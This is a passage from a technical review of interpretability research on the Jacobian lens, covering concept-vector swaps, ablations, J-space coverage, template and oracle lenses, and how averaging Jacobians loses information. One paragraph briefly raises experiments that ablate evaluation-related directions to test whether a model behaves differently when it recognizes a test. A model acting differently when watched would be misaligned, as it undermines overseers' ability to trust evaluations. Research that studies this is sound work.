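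Directions from the logit and tuned lenses can also affect a model's output, so Barez and colleagues go too far in concluding that these lenses are mainly decoding tools with little use in interventions. Belrose and colleagues found that removing directions important to the tuned lens had similar effects on the lens and the model. Gurnee and colleagues note that Li and colleagues had earlier used the logit lens to find the intermediate step in two-hop questions, then redirected the answer by editing along the directions it gave. The J-lens vectors seem to improve on directions that already had some effect.

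An ablation also needs a control to check that removing the particular concept causes the damage. Wang and Reid took questions that Qwen3.6-27B answered correctly and ablated the J-lens vector for the concept each question was about. The model kept 72% of its correct answers, but it kept all of them when they ablated the vector for an unrelated word. They also ablated the ten J-lens vectors that best reconstructed the activation at each layer and position. This left 64% of the answers correct, compared with 97% when they removed the same number of directions for random tokens.

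The other 64% or 72% of answers may still have depended on the concept, because an ablation that is too narrow or too brief can have no effect. Wang and Reid showed this in Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times in succession. Removing a single concept's vector during the second run left all 42 correct answers intact, while removing the ten best-fitting vectors during the same run left only 6. Later runs could apparently restore one missing concept from the surrounding information, but could not make up for the larger loss. Swaps also worked better when they lasted longer. They succeeded in 38% of trials when they covered the second, third and fourth runs, but in only 21% to 29% when they covered just one.

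### Splitting a concept's vector in two

Successful swaps show that J-lens vectors can redirect an answer, but any direction that carries the concept might do the same. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues found concept vectors without using the lens and split each one into two parts. The first part was the closest approximation they found using a few J-lens vectors in non-negative amounts, and the second was the remainder. They then performed swaps with each part separately.

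The first test was on verbal reports. The model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When it chose soccer, swapping the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" direction changed its answer to "Rugby". The full experiment covered fourteen categories and used only targets that were not already among the model's ten most likely answers. Swaps along the J-lens vectors brought the target into the five most likely answers in 88% of trials. Wang and Reid's corresponding figure for Qwen3.6-27B is 69%.

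Gurnee and colleagues computed a separate vector for each concept by recording the activation just before the model's response to "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name, then subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. The J-lens part of each vector, made from 16 J-lens vectors, accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of its variance. They scaled all the edits to the same size to make the comparison fair.

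They used a different method for the two-hop questions because the intermediate concept does not appear in the prompt. For each concept, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. Here the J-lens part came from 25 J-lens vectors and typically explained 10% to 15% of the variance. They tested 90 prompts and counted a swap as successful only if the target's answer ranked first.

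| Directions used in the swap | Report: target in top five | Two-hop: target's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-lens part of the separate vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The report result follows partly from how the lens works, since removing J-lens vectors from a concept's vector should reduce its effect on which word the model says. The two-hop result is more informative because the experimenters swap an intermediate concept and measure the effect on a different word. Swapping the J-lens part was as effective as swapping the J-lens vectors themselves, and more than twice as effective as swapping the remainder.

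The last row of the table gives the results of a test of how editing the remainder changes the answer. The edit might lead later layers to recompute the new concept and write it along the J-lens directions, which would then change the answer. To prevent this, Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their values from the unedited run. The success rate fell from 5% to zero for reports and from 28% to 6% for two-hop questions, which suggests that most of the remainder's effect passes through the J-lens directions. However, holding the coordinates fixed also keeps the original concept in place. If the J-lens part still indicates China while the remainder indicates France, the result may partly reflect which signal has more influence.

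Equal scaling also affects how to interpret the report result. The figures of 59% and 5% compare the two parts at equal length, but in the original vector the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-lens part. This is because the J-lens part accounts for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, which corresponds to about a quarter of its length. A related experiment by Gurnee and colleagues partly addresses this concern. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, steered with a concept's vector during the user's message, and asked what the model noticed. The J-lens part led the model to name the concept nearly as often as a J-lens vector did. The remainder rarely did so, even at several times the strength.

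That experiment may not work on other models. Sonnet 4.5 named the concept in most trials with J-lens vectors, but Wang and Reid found no such effect on Qwen3.6-27B. The most successful concept ranked only 173rd in Qwen's predictions. Ouro-2.6B ranked the concept first in 31% of trials.

Such a small part of a vector can have most of the effect because variance and influence are different quantities. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* proves that a direction found by averaging Jacobians can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance in activations.

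### Other explanations for a successful swap

The J-lens vector for an intermediate concept might already contain part of the answer. If the "spider" vector pointed slightly towards "8" and the "ant" vector slightly towards "6", swapping them could change the answer without the model using the animal to find the number. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by applying swaps in different ranges of layers. If the intermediate swap worked by inserting part of the answer, it should take effect at the same depth as a direct swap of the answers. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

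The arithmetic prompt gives even clearer evidence against this explanation. In "(4+17)*2+7=", swapping 42 for 63 made the model answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Swapping 21 for 63 made it answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the vector for 63 simply favoured one particular answer, both swaps should have favoured that answer. Instead, the result depended on which intermediate value 63 replaced. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

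Neel Nanda raises the possibility that some two-hop questions don't require two steps. In a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne, the word "champagne" might activate a direction for general "Frenchness", while the request for a capital separately activates a direction for capital cities. "Paris" could then be roughly the sum of the two directions. Swapping "France" for "China" would replace the Frenchness and change the answer, even if the model had never identified the country and then looked up its capital.

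Nanda thinks the difference in depth makes it unlikely that "France" and "Paris" both express a shared Frenchness in Claude. If they did, swapping either one should work about equally well at a given layer, but in the relevant layers the intermediate swap worked much better. In his team's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, however, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts. Wang and Reid's success rate of 52% on the same model doesn't resolve this, because the answer would be expected to change under either explanation.

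The Frenchness explanation may also account for some of the argument swaps. They worked best for countries, whose names, capitals and languages are closely related, and failed for number words, where a shared direction is harder to imagine. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this pattern could also come from how strongly each concept appeared in the activation. It is hard for a shared direction to explain the arithmetic swaps, since 63 led to different answers in different places. A shared direction may still play a part in some of the country results, particularly on Qwen.

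Experiments that let the model write a long response have another problem. Ablating the J-lens vector for "fake" tends to make the model less likely to write "fake", because that is what the vector measures. Each word the model writes becomes input for later words, so leaving one out can change the rest of the response. Nanda raises this concern about experiments that ablate evaluation-related directions and then measure the model's behaviour. The behaviour may change because the model no longer recognizes a test, or only because it no longer writes the words that would have led it to act differently. The two-hop and argument swaps avoid this problem because they measure a single prediction, and the answer is a different word from the edited concept.

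Ablating a concept's vector can make the model more likely to say the corresponding word, depending on the layers and the task. Gurnee and colleagues used 63 prompts that implied a concept without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. Ablating the "France" vector in late layers, between 75% and 92% of the model's depth, made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Ablating it between 38% and 54% of the depth hardly affected the model's ability to name the country when asked to, but made it about five times as likely to name the country by mistake when asked for a different one. Removing another country's vector by the same amount had a smaller effect. The model therefore seems to use the concept in these earlier layers to work out what to avoid.

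This makes it plausible that ablations in earlier layers can change the reasoning behind a long response, but doesn't show that they did in any particular experiment. A more direct test would block the same words from the model's output, leave its activations unedited, and compare its behaviour with its behaviour under ablation. If the behaviour changed just as much, the missing words would be enough to explain the effect.

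## How much of an activation the token directions cover

Experimenters took vectors that each represented one concept chosen in advance and split each vector into a J-lens part and a remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for no more than 15% of the variance but had most of the effect on the model's answers. An ordinary activation holds many concepts at once, along with whatever else the model needs to process the text. Measuring how much of it the J-lens vectors cover requires a definition of coverage under which they don't cover everything.

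### A union of cones

The span of the J-lens vectors (all sums of their multiples) is the usual choice in linear algebra, but it is too broad to be useful here. GPT-2 has 50,257 J-lens vectors at each layer but only 1,600 dimensions, so the vectors can span the whole residual stream. Every activation would then be a combination of J-lens vectors, even if it had nothing to do with any word. Each activation could also be written as infinitely many such combinations, with no reason to prefer one over another.

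In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the number of vectors and rule out negative amounts. For a chosen number k, the J-space at a layer is the set of all vectors of the form

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_kv_k, with every a_i ≥ 0

where v₁ to v_k are any k of the layer's J-lens vectors. Each choice of k vectors gives a cone with its tip at zero, and the J-space is all of these cones together. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in the J-space, and its non-J-space component is what remains after subtracting that point.

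For example, take two dimensions, k = 1, and three J-lens vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The J-space then consists of three rays starting at zero. The activation (1.2, 1.6) lies on the third ray, so the J-space covers all of it. The activation (−1, 0) has no positive component along any of the rays, so its nearest point in the J-space is zero and the J-space covers none of it. The J-space is not a subspace, because it contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their sum, (1, 1). With k = 2, it would also include everything between the first two rays.

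The formula in the paper's appendix differs slightly from this definition. It projects the activation onto the span of k vectors, which allows negative amounts, so (−1, 0) would count as fully covered. The paper's text and measurements use non-negative amounts.

### Gradient pursuit and the choice of 25

Finding the nearest point exactly would mean trying every possible set of k vectors. For GPT-2 and k = 25, there are more than 10⁹² sets. Gurnee and colleagues use gradient pursuit, an approximate method that builds up one set step by step. It starts with a remainder r equal to the activation h and repeats three steps:

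1. Find the J-lens vector with the largest dot product with r, and add it to the set.
2. Adjust the amounts of all the vectors in the set by one step in the direction that shrinks r fastest, keeping them non-negative.
3. Subtract the new combination from h to get a new r.

The method stops when the set has k vectors. Recomputing the best amounts from scratch in each round would be more accurate, but a single gradient step takes less computation.

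The words that gradient pursuit selects can differ from the top words of an ordinary readout. In the earlier example of a coordinate swap, the vector for "spider" was (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" was (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation was (2, 0, 5). Their dot products with the activation are 2 and 1.2, so a readout would list both words. Gradient pursuit picks "spider" first, with an amount of 2, which leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 5). The remainder has a dot product of zero with "ant", so the method does not select it. Removing overlap usually gives a less repetitive list. But the method never undoes a choice, so it can select the vector for a similar but wrong word when a concept is still forming. In the arithmetic prompt whose intermediate result is 21, it sometimes chose the vectors for 26, 29 or "twent".

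Using more J-lens vectors (a larger k) always gives a closer fit, so choosing k requires a stopping rule. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-lens vectors with an equally large set of random directions. They add J-lens vectors until the next one would improve the fit by less than the random set would, and call the number at that point the occupancy. Occupancy varies with context, but in Sonnet 4.5 it is near zero in the first third of the layers and has a median of about 25 through the middle layers. The usual choice of k is based on this median, though some experiments use 10 or 16.

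The random set also matters for measuring the variance explained, because with tens of thousands of directions to choose from, some will match any activation by chance. In 1,600 dimensions, the best of 50,257 random directions would account for about 1% of an activation's squared length, and the best 25 together for roughly a fifth. Gurnee and colleagues subtract the share that the random set explains from the share that the J-lens vectors explain. The difference is at most 10% at every layer they report. The well-known 10% figure is therefore the excess over chance, and the raw share must be higher.

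Random directions are a fairly easy control to beat. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so J-lens vectors that lay along the high-variance directions would explain much of the variance even if their tokens were irrelevant. A control with the same uneven spread would probably lower the figure, so the conclusion that most of the variance lies outside the J-space looks safe.

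### Twenty-five vectors, but fewer ideas

To test whether the occupancy matches the number of concepts the model represents at once, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 lists of 80 words and checked, at each comma, which of the words ranked in the top 25 of a readout from any of the middle layers. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read ranked that high at a time, and this number stayed the same as the list went on. At a single layer, the number was one or two.

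Lists from one category gave a very different result. After the model had read only the first few animals, nearly all 80 were present, including those it had not yet read. The model was probably representing the category "animal", which raised the scores of many animal words together, rather than remembering individual words. When the list changed from animals to colours, the colours displaced most of the animals after a single word.

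Competition for space also depends on the task. When the model had to think about citrus fruits and farm animals while copying a sentence, the two subjects appeared at the same tokens about as often as expected by chance (46%, versus 53% in a control). When it had to think about citrus fruits and solve a sum, the fruits and the answer appeared at the same token only 9% of the time, versus 29% in the control.

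Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suggest that the count of 25 is too high, because several tokens may describe one object or scene. In a separate piece in the same collection, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long point out that the count can be too high or too low. The vocabulary may have separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien", which would count one concept three times, but no token for "sheepdog", which would leave that concept out. The occupancy is therefore a count of vectors, not a reliable upper or lower limit on the number of concepts.

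### What lies outside

Sparse autoencoders provide another way to estimate coverage. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to each feature and measured the excess kurtosis of the token scores. A high value means that a few tokens score far above the rest, as one would expect if the feature is close to a few J-lens vectors.

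Some features with high kurtosis simply make the model write a particular next word, so Gurnee and colleagues excluded them. They classed a feature as an output feature if, in the contexts that activate it most strongly, the actual next token was among its top ten lens tokens more than 10% of the time. At any layer, at most about 15% of the dictionary's features passed the kurtosis threshold and were not output features.

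One feature that passed has "limit" as its top token, in several languages. It responds to phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", where the word "limit" is not about to appear. Features with low kurtosis mostly track syntax and formatting. One responds to the variable in a loop that counts down, another to the first digit of a page range in a citation. A model needs this information to write correctly, but it is hard to name in a single word. Sparse autoencoders don't necessarily divide activations the way the model does, so the 15% is a rough figure.

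Much of what lies outside the J-space also affects the output. For the prompt "(4+17)*2+7=", Gurnee and colleagues graphed how the J-lens vectors at each layer and position influence those in later layers, and included a node for each remainder (the part of an activation outside the J-space). The Jacobian lens describes this calculation unusually well, and the graph has separate nodes for 21, 42, 49 and "doubled". Even so, most of the influence on the answer flows through the remainders. The number 2 has no node of its own and contributes only through the remainder at its position.

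### Tasks that depend on the J-space

In the coordinate swaps, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the author that Sonnet 4.5 named but not the language it wrote in. The model also gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello in the passage's language and the franc as the currency before the euro. Across the eight passages, answers to questions like these reflected the swap on essentially every trial.

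In the experiment on line lengths, the readouts changed with the task. They contained no number tokens when the model only had to break the lines correctly. When it had to state the length of a line, number tokens appeared at twenty positions in one passage. They appeared at more positions still when it had to give the first letter of the number, although it never wrote the number. Ranking the three tasks by how many positions had number tokens gave the same order in eleven passages.

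Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether an instruction changes the rest of the activation or only the J-space component. They showed the model some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the readouts, but the instruction hardly changed the output of a probe that distinguishes real Python from other code, once the probe's own J-space component had been removed. Across four such properties, including verb tense and capitalization, the instruction shifted the probe's output by at most about one standard deviation, while text that really had the property shifted it by three to six. Real past-tense sentences strongly activated the tense probe even when "past" ranked far down the readout.

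For a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the J-space as the model ran. At each position in a chosen range of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the activation's component along each one. They exempted the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens in the unedited run, so that the ablation wouldn't simply stop the model from giving its answer. The light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers.

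The heavy version of the ablation reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero. It had a much smaller effect on most next-token predictions in ordinary text. Where predictions changed, the model often produced fluent but generic text. One of these predictions required inferring a botanist's nationality from a species name, and another required inferring the subject of a clinical paper.

Gurnee and colleagues then ran fourteen tasks:

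| Effect of the ablation on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Score stays at or near normal, even with heavy ablation | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging grammar (CoLA) |
| Score falls well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 without ablation | Decoding a Caesar cipher, analogies, summaries, trivia questions (TriviaQA), two-hop questions, translation, writing sonnets |
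| Score falls much less if the model writes out its steps | School mathematics problems (GSM8K), with and without written reasoning |

They conclude that the model needs the J-space for flexible reasoning but not for more automatic processing. The mathematics problems support this well. A model that writes "21" in its output can read it later, so it has less need to hold the number in its activations.

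The rest of the table also fits a simpler description. Most of the tasks the model could still do involve choosing among given options or copying from a passage, while those it could no longer do involve producing something new. MMLU and TriviaQA both test knowledge, but only MMLU supplies the possible answers. The ablation also exempted only the likely next words from removal. In a translation or a sonnet, it could have removed words the model would write a little later, which would damage the output without affecting any reasoning. This doesn't explain the collapse on two-hop questions, where the answer is short and separate swap experiments show that the intermediate concept matters.

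Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space. They suggest that one could define automatic tasks as those that don't need it. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition, and it would need an independent measure of automaticity to be an empirical finding.

One proposed test avoids this problem by changing only the distance between two words. In each input sequence, the first word determines the last, so that "violin" always leads to "river", and the number of unrelated words between them varies. Dehaene and colleagues report preliminary results in which ablating the J-space impairs prediction of the last word when the gap is long, but not when the two words are adjacent.

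### Amplification and relay

If many parts of the model use these directions, its weights should show some trace of it. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions of length 1 into the MLP of the next layer and measured the size of the output:

gain of v = ‖MLP(v)‖ / median of ‖MLP(d)‖ over random directions d

Before the middle layers, J-lens vectors have a gain of about 1, the same as random directions. Their gain rises to roughly 10 in the middle layers and falls again near the end. The gain stays near 1 throughout for the directions that individual MLP units write to.

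A second measurement compares the units' weights with two equally large sets of directions, the J-lens vectors and the weights of units in neighbouring layers. The share of units whose closest match is a J-lens vector rises from about 15% in the early layers to between 60% and 65% in the middle ones, against 50% by chance. Comparisons with sparse autoencoder features show that units read from directions close to the J-space mostly in the earlier part of this range and write to them mostly in the later part.

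To study how attention heads move J-lens vectors between positions, Gurnee and colleagues examined the matrix that determines what each head writes when it attends to a given vector. They looked for heads that lengthen J-lens vectors and keep them distinct, so that the vector for "spider" still represents "spider" at the new position. The best 1% of heads in the middle layers scored much higher on both measures than the best heads for other sets of directions. One of those sets was the same J-lens vectors after a random rotation, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them.

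Removing these heads changed the readouts far more than the output. At the most affected layers, 67% of the readout's top 25 tokens remained, compared with 86% after removing the same number of random heads. The model's most likely next token changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. In the experiment that asks the model whether someone has implanted a thought, the model named the implanted concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Removing random heads caused no similar drop.

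Some of the gain in the next MLP follows from the method, because a J-lens vector is an average gradient and so favours directions that later layers respond to strongly. Butlin and his co-authors similarly think the vectors' wide influence could come from many unrelated mechanisms. They also note that the scores for attention heads are averages, so each head might relay only some of the vectors, or relay them imperfectly.

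The sparse autoencoder features provide a somewhat more independent check because their training doesn't involve the Jacobian. Features with high kurtosis also had the highest gain. Ranking features by kurtosis doesn't directly select for large effects, because kurtosis depends on the shape of the score distribution rather than its scale. In some early-middle layers, these features had higher gain than the J-lens vectors, which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign that the J-lens vectors only approximate the directions the model uses.

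### The global workspace interpretation

Gurnee and colleagues designed many of these experiments around global workspace theory, which holds that the brain consists of many specialized processes and that information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared store that all of them can read. They argue that the J-space works similarly, since it is small, the model can report its contents, and many later computations use them. They make no claim about subjective experience and note that a transformer has no clearly separate modules and no feedback loops within a single pass. Dehaene and colleagues add that the brain's workspace is thought to rely on dedicated neurons, while the J-space shares its units with everything else. Butlin and colleagues accept that some representations have a privileged role but don't think the evidence yet shows that these form one connected system. The measurements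 of coverage and causal effect don't depend on this debate.

### Vectors for whole words and phrases

The J-space can contain only concepts that a single token can name. A concept such as "prompt injection" shows up as separate tokens, "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. One can't simply differentiate the score of a multi-token term, because the model scores the second token only after the first is in the context.

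The template lens, which earlier supplied the vector for "Tchaikovsky", gets around this by avoiding derivatives. Gurnee and colleagues drew up a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word w, they had Claude write short passages on varied subjects that stop just before w would naturally appear. They averaged the activations at the last position of these passages to get μ_w, and computed

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

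Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages, λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable, and t_w is the template for w. Subtracting μ removes what all the passages have in common, and multiplying by the inverse covariance reduces the weight of directions along which activations vary a lot. Suppose μ_w differs from μ by (5, 1), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances 100 and 1. If we ignore λ, the template is (0.05, 1). The first coordinate has the larger difference but the smaller entry in the template, because a difference of 5 is small for a coordinate with a standard deviation of 10.

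A template is a direction that separates contexts where the model is about to output a token w from contexts where it isn't. Under idealized conditions, Stein's lemma implies that the template approximates a J-lens vector. To read an activation, one takes its dot product with each template. Steering and swaps work as before.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the two lenses on 126 two-hop prompts whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long, counting how often each lens placed the concept in its top ten. The Jacobian lens did well on single tokens but much worse on longer words, and averaging the scores of a word's tokens didn't help. The template lens did about equally well at every length. On single tokens, it was slightly worse than the Jacobian lens at reading the concept and modestly better at swaps. Both differences reversed on the original set of 50 single-token prompts, so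 neither lens has a clear advantage on single tokens.

The template lens has several faults apart from its tendency to jump ahead to the answer:

- In the last layer, where a readout ought to match the output, the word that the model went on to write was in the top ten only 67% of the time.
- A few words appear near the top in many unrelated texts. Gurnee and colleagues delete these from the vocabulary, which works but doesn't explain them.
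- Each word takes a few hundred runs of the model, and someone has to choose the vocabulary beforehand.

Adding new vectors to the lens can only enlarge the J-space for a given k, but it is useful to know by how much. Gurnee and colleagues propose comparing two candidate spaces F and G through their distances from real activations:

difference = √E[(d_F(h) − d_G(h))²]

where d_F(h) is the distance from h to the nearest point in F. This measure doesn't require the two spaces to use the same vectors. It has a blind spot, though. If every activation lies along (1, 1), the horizontal and vertical axes are equally far from all of them, so the difference is zero even though the two axes capture different coordinates.

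### The oracle lens

A 12,700-word list can't feasibly be extended to every possible phrase, so the oracle lens, which Gurnee and colleagues built for Haiku 4.5, generates its own phrases. One additional model, the "reconstructor", is trained to turn any phrase into the corresponding template vector. A second, the "oracle", takes an activation and generates several phrases. Reinforcement learning rewards the oracle when a non-negative combination of the phrases' vectors comes close to the activation. The reconstructor stays fixed during this stage, which prevents the two models from developing a code in which the phrases lose their ordinary meaning.

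In one example, a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller. Before the model had begun its reply, the oracle produced "this dosage be toxic". In another, the model was reading faulty code, and the oracle produced "delete keys while iterating" and the name of the error the code would cause. At most positions, the phrases look like guesses at the text to come. At full stops, line breaks and similar boundaries, they are more often comments on the situation. The reward doesn't distinguish between these positions, so the difference probably comes from the activations.

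The phrases accounted for 31% of the variance on average. This figure is not comparable with the 10% for the J-space, because the 31% comes from a different model and applies to activations that Gurnee and colleagues first rescaled to vary equally in every direction. The phrases are much easier to interpret than a list of fragments, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that the model uses what the phrase describes. They would need the same intervention tests as the J-lens vectors.

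### Chinese tokens for "what does this mean"

Different models can also have different vocabularies. Qwen's includes many Chinese tokens, and a single one can express what takes several words in English. In their replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, also included in the collection of commentaries, Nanda and his colleagues noticed four tokens that kept appearing together. Three, including 是什么意思, mean roughly "what does it mean", and the fourth means "this sentence".

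The researchers first saw these four tokens in the readout at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,". The words could be ordinary prose, but the line break suggests a poem or song. "Song" or "poem" appeared in the readout soon after the four tokens. When the researchers added text that made the genre clear, the four tokens became less prominent and the genre appeared earlier. The tokens also appeared on crossword clues, wordplay and gibberish, and much less often on Wikipedia articles.

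To test whether the tokens matter, the researchers steered Qwen away from them on prompts that could be read in two ways, such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat". Qwen normally recognized the pun on "beat", but in one steered response it praised the egg's nutritional value instead. Across 50 responses to each of six prompts, steering away from these tokens reduced the recognition of puns, rhymes and wordplay more than steering with the comparison vectors did. The researchers used the strongest steering that left the text coherent, and counted only coherent responses that stayed on the subject.

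Their best guess is that the tokens mark a step in which the model identifies what kind of text it is processing. The evidence is preliminary. Steering at any single position had no effect, and ablating the tokens had little effect. The tokens could also be a by-product of confusion. Alternatively, Chinese web pages may often follow an unfamiliar phrase with exactly this question, in which case the readout may partly reflect what usually comes next in such texts. That would explain why the tokens appear, but it would not so easily explain why steering away from them makes the model miss a pun.

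Nanda and his colleagues suspect that models with mainly English vocabularies contain something similar, which the Jacobian lens would miss because no single English token means "what does this sentence mean". If they are right, the difference between a Qwen readout and a Claude readout could come entirely from the models' vocabularies rather than from what they compute.

### A list does not show relations

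Even with a complete vocabulary, a readout wouldn't show how the concepts are related. If it contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", we can't tell whether the model represents the claim that spiders have eight legs or only the three separate concepts. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "bag of concepts" and think it plausible that the model also represents relations and roles, which their method can't detect.

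A list of words doesn't show what role each one plays, which is easy to overlook because readers supply the roles automatically. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" could produce the same list. Butlin and his co-authors suggest that a model might have separate representations for a dog that acts and a dog that something happens to. No token distinguishes the two, so both would appear in the readout as "dog". The phrases from the oracle lens can express such relations, but the lens reconstructs the activation by adding one vector per phrase, so it also treats the phrases as separate items.

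## Which directions survive averaging

All the J-lens vectors at a layer come from one average Jacobian, so an effect that cancels in the average can't appear in any readout, however strong it is in each text. Two contexts are enough to show this. Suppose their Jacobians are

J₁ = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and J₂ = [[1, −1], [0, 1]]

In the first context, raising the activation's second coordinate raises the output's first coordinate by the same amount. In the second context, it lowers the output's first coordinate by that amount. The average is

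J = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]

This is the identity matrix, so it shows no effect of the second coordinate on the first. The Jacobian lens would give the same readouts as the logit lens here, even though the later layers change the activation in both contexts.

### What the average measures correctly

The average Jacobian J still gives the mean effect of adding the same small vector d to activations in many texts, which is Jd to first order. In the example, a push to the second coordinate raises the first in half the cases and lowers it in the other half, so the mean change is zero. Murphy and Brostow work out the mean change for steering at every position of a text. A J-lens vector is therefore still the best push towards its token on average, even if the Jacobians vary greatly from text to text.

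This guarantee does not cover the average's singular values, which can be unlike those of any matrix being averaged. Suppose the Jacobian in one context multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1, and the Jacobian in another context does the reverse. Each Jacobian amplifies one coordinate more than the other, but their average multiplies both by 2.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, by Ostrow and colleagues, generalizes this example to any number of channels. It also compares averages with individual Jacobians in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B, using 96 texts that range from Swahili Wikipedia articles to contracts and recipes. In all four models, the average differed from the individual Jacobians in its singular values and singular vectors. The comparison consists of two-dimensional plots, which show that the average is unusual but not how much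 this matters for a readout.

Averaging JᵀJ instead of J avoids cancellation. The squared length of the response to a push d is dᵀJᵀJd, which is never negative, so responses in different contexts can't cancel. For the two Jacobians at the start of this section, the average of JᵀJ is [[1, 0], [0, 2]], which correctly shows that the second coordinate has the larger effect. But this matrix measures only how far the output moves, so it can't show which words become more likely.

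Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, used a version of this matrix, weighted by the effect on next-token probabilities, to choose which directions of GPT-2 small's activations to keep. This worked no better than keeping the directions with the most variance. Quemy attributes the result to averaging, which blurs the differences between the Jacobians at each position. Averaging can therefore lose useful information even when nothing cancels. The matrix was more useful as a training target for a compression method.

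### Three factors

Ostrow and colleagues identify which directions keep a large effect after averaging. Let K(c, τ) be the Jacobian of the final activation τ positions later with respect to the activation in context c. The number τ is the lag. Their version of the lens averages K over lags from 1 to some maximum, and then over contexts. For a direction d of length 1, define

A = average over contexts and lags of ‖K(c, τ)d‖

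B = average over contexts of ‖average over lags of K(c, τ)d‖

A is the response magnitude, the typical size of the response to a small push along d. B is smaller if the responses at different lags within a text partly cancel. The lag coherence is B/A, and the context coherence is ‖Jd‖/B. Both lie between 0 and 1, because an average of vectors is never longer than their average length. Multiplying the three factors gives

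A × (B/A) × (‖Jd‖/B) = ‖Jd‖

The leading input singular direction of J is the unit vector d that maximizes ‖Jd‖, and that maximum is the leading singular value. Each later input direction maximizes ‖Jd‖ among the unit vectors perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

Suppose a push along d changes a single number in the output. In one text, the number rises by 3 at the next position and by 1 at the position after that. In another text, it rises by 1 at the first of these positions and falls by 3 at the second. The response magnitude is 2, the average size of these four changes. Averaging within each text gives 2 and −1, whose average size is 1.5, so the lag coherence is 1.5/2 = 0.75. The average of 2 and −1 is 0.5, so the context coherence is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. The product of the three factors is 0.5.

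A direction that indicates a text's language should have a large response magnitude because it affects nearly every later word. A direction that indicates that the current word needs one more fragment matters for only one token, so its average response over many lags is small.

Ostrow and colleagues illustrate lag coherence by contrasting a document's topic with word type. The topic makes much the same words more likely at every position, while the expected word type changes from one word to the next. A direction for "a noun comes next" may raise the scores of nouns now and lower them one position later. For context coherence, they imagine a text stating that today is opposite day. A direction that usually makes the model output "big" might then make it output "small".

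A direction can have high context coherence and still have no effect in most texts. Suppose a push produces a response of 100 in one context out of a hundred and none in the others. The response magnitude is 1, and both coherences are 1 because no other response cancels the nonzero one. This may matter in practice, since Yan and colleagues found that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians.

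The three-factor formula holds for any collection of matrices, so learning anything about language models from it requires measuring how the factors vary in a real model. Shafran and Geva found that, in early layers, the best steering directions for the same concept were nearly perpendicular across texts, which suggests that context coherence is often low.

The formula also concerns the singular directions of J, whereas readouts use J-lens vectors. If J has output directions p₁, p₂, … and input directions q₁, q₂, …, with singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, then the J-lens vector of a token with adjusted unembedding row u is

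Jᵀu = σ₁(p₁ · u)q₁ + σ₂(p₂ · u)q₂ + …

Each J-lens vector is therefore a mixture of the input directions. An input direction contributes a lot if it has a large singular value and its output direction aligns with the token's row. A token whose row aligns only with output directions that have small singular values still gets a J-lens vector, but that vector consists mostly of input directions whose effects were small or largely cancelled in the average.

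In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) tested how much the weakest directions matter by removing the lowest-ranked 768 of the 2,304 directions in Gemma-2-2B's activations. On a scale where 0% is the loss with the whole activation set to zero and 100% is the loss of the unmodified model, the altered model scored 95% at layer 12 and 92% at layer 20. Setting a whole activation to zero increases the loss enormously, so a shortfall of 5% to 8% may still be substantial. Noroozi and colleagues note that a direction with a small average effect may matter in specific contexts, as the second coordinate does in the cancellation example.

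### Growth across layers

The response magnitude is closely related to the Lyapunov exponent, a standard measure of how fast a small disturbance grows in a changing system such as the weather. If a disturbance starts with length 1 and has length L after T steps, its exponent over those steps is

χ = (1/T) log L

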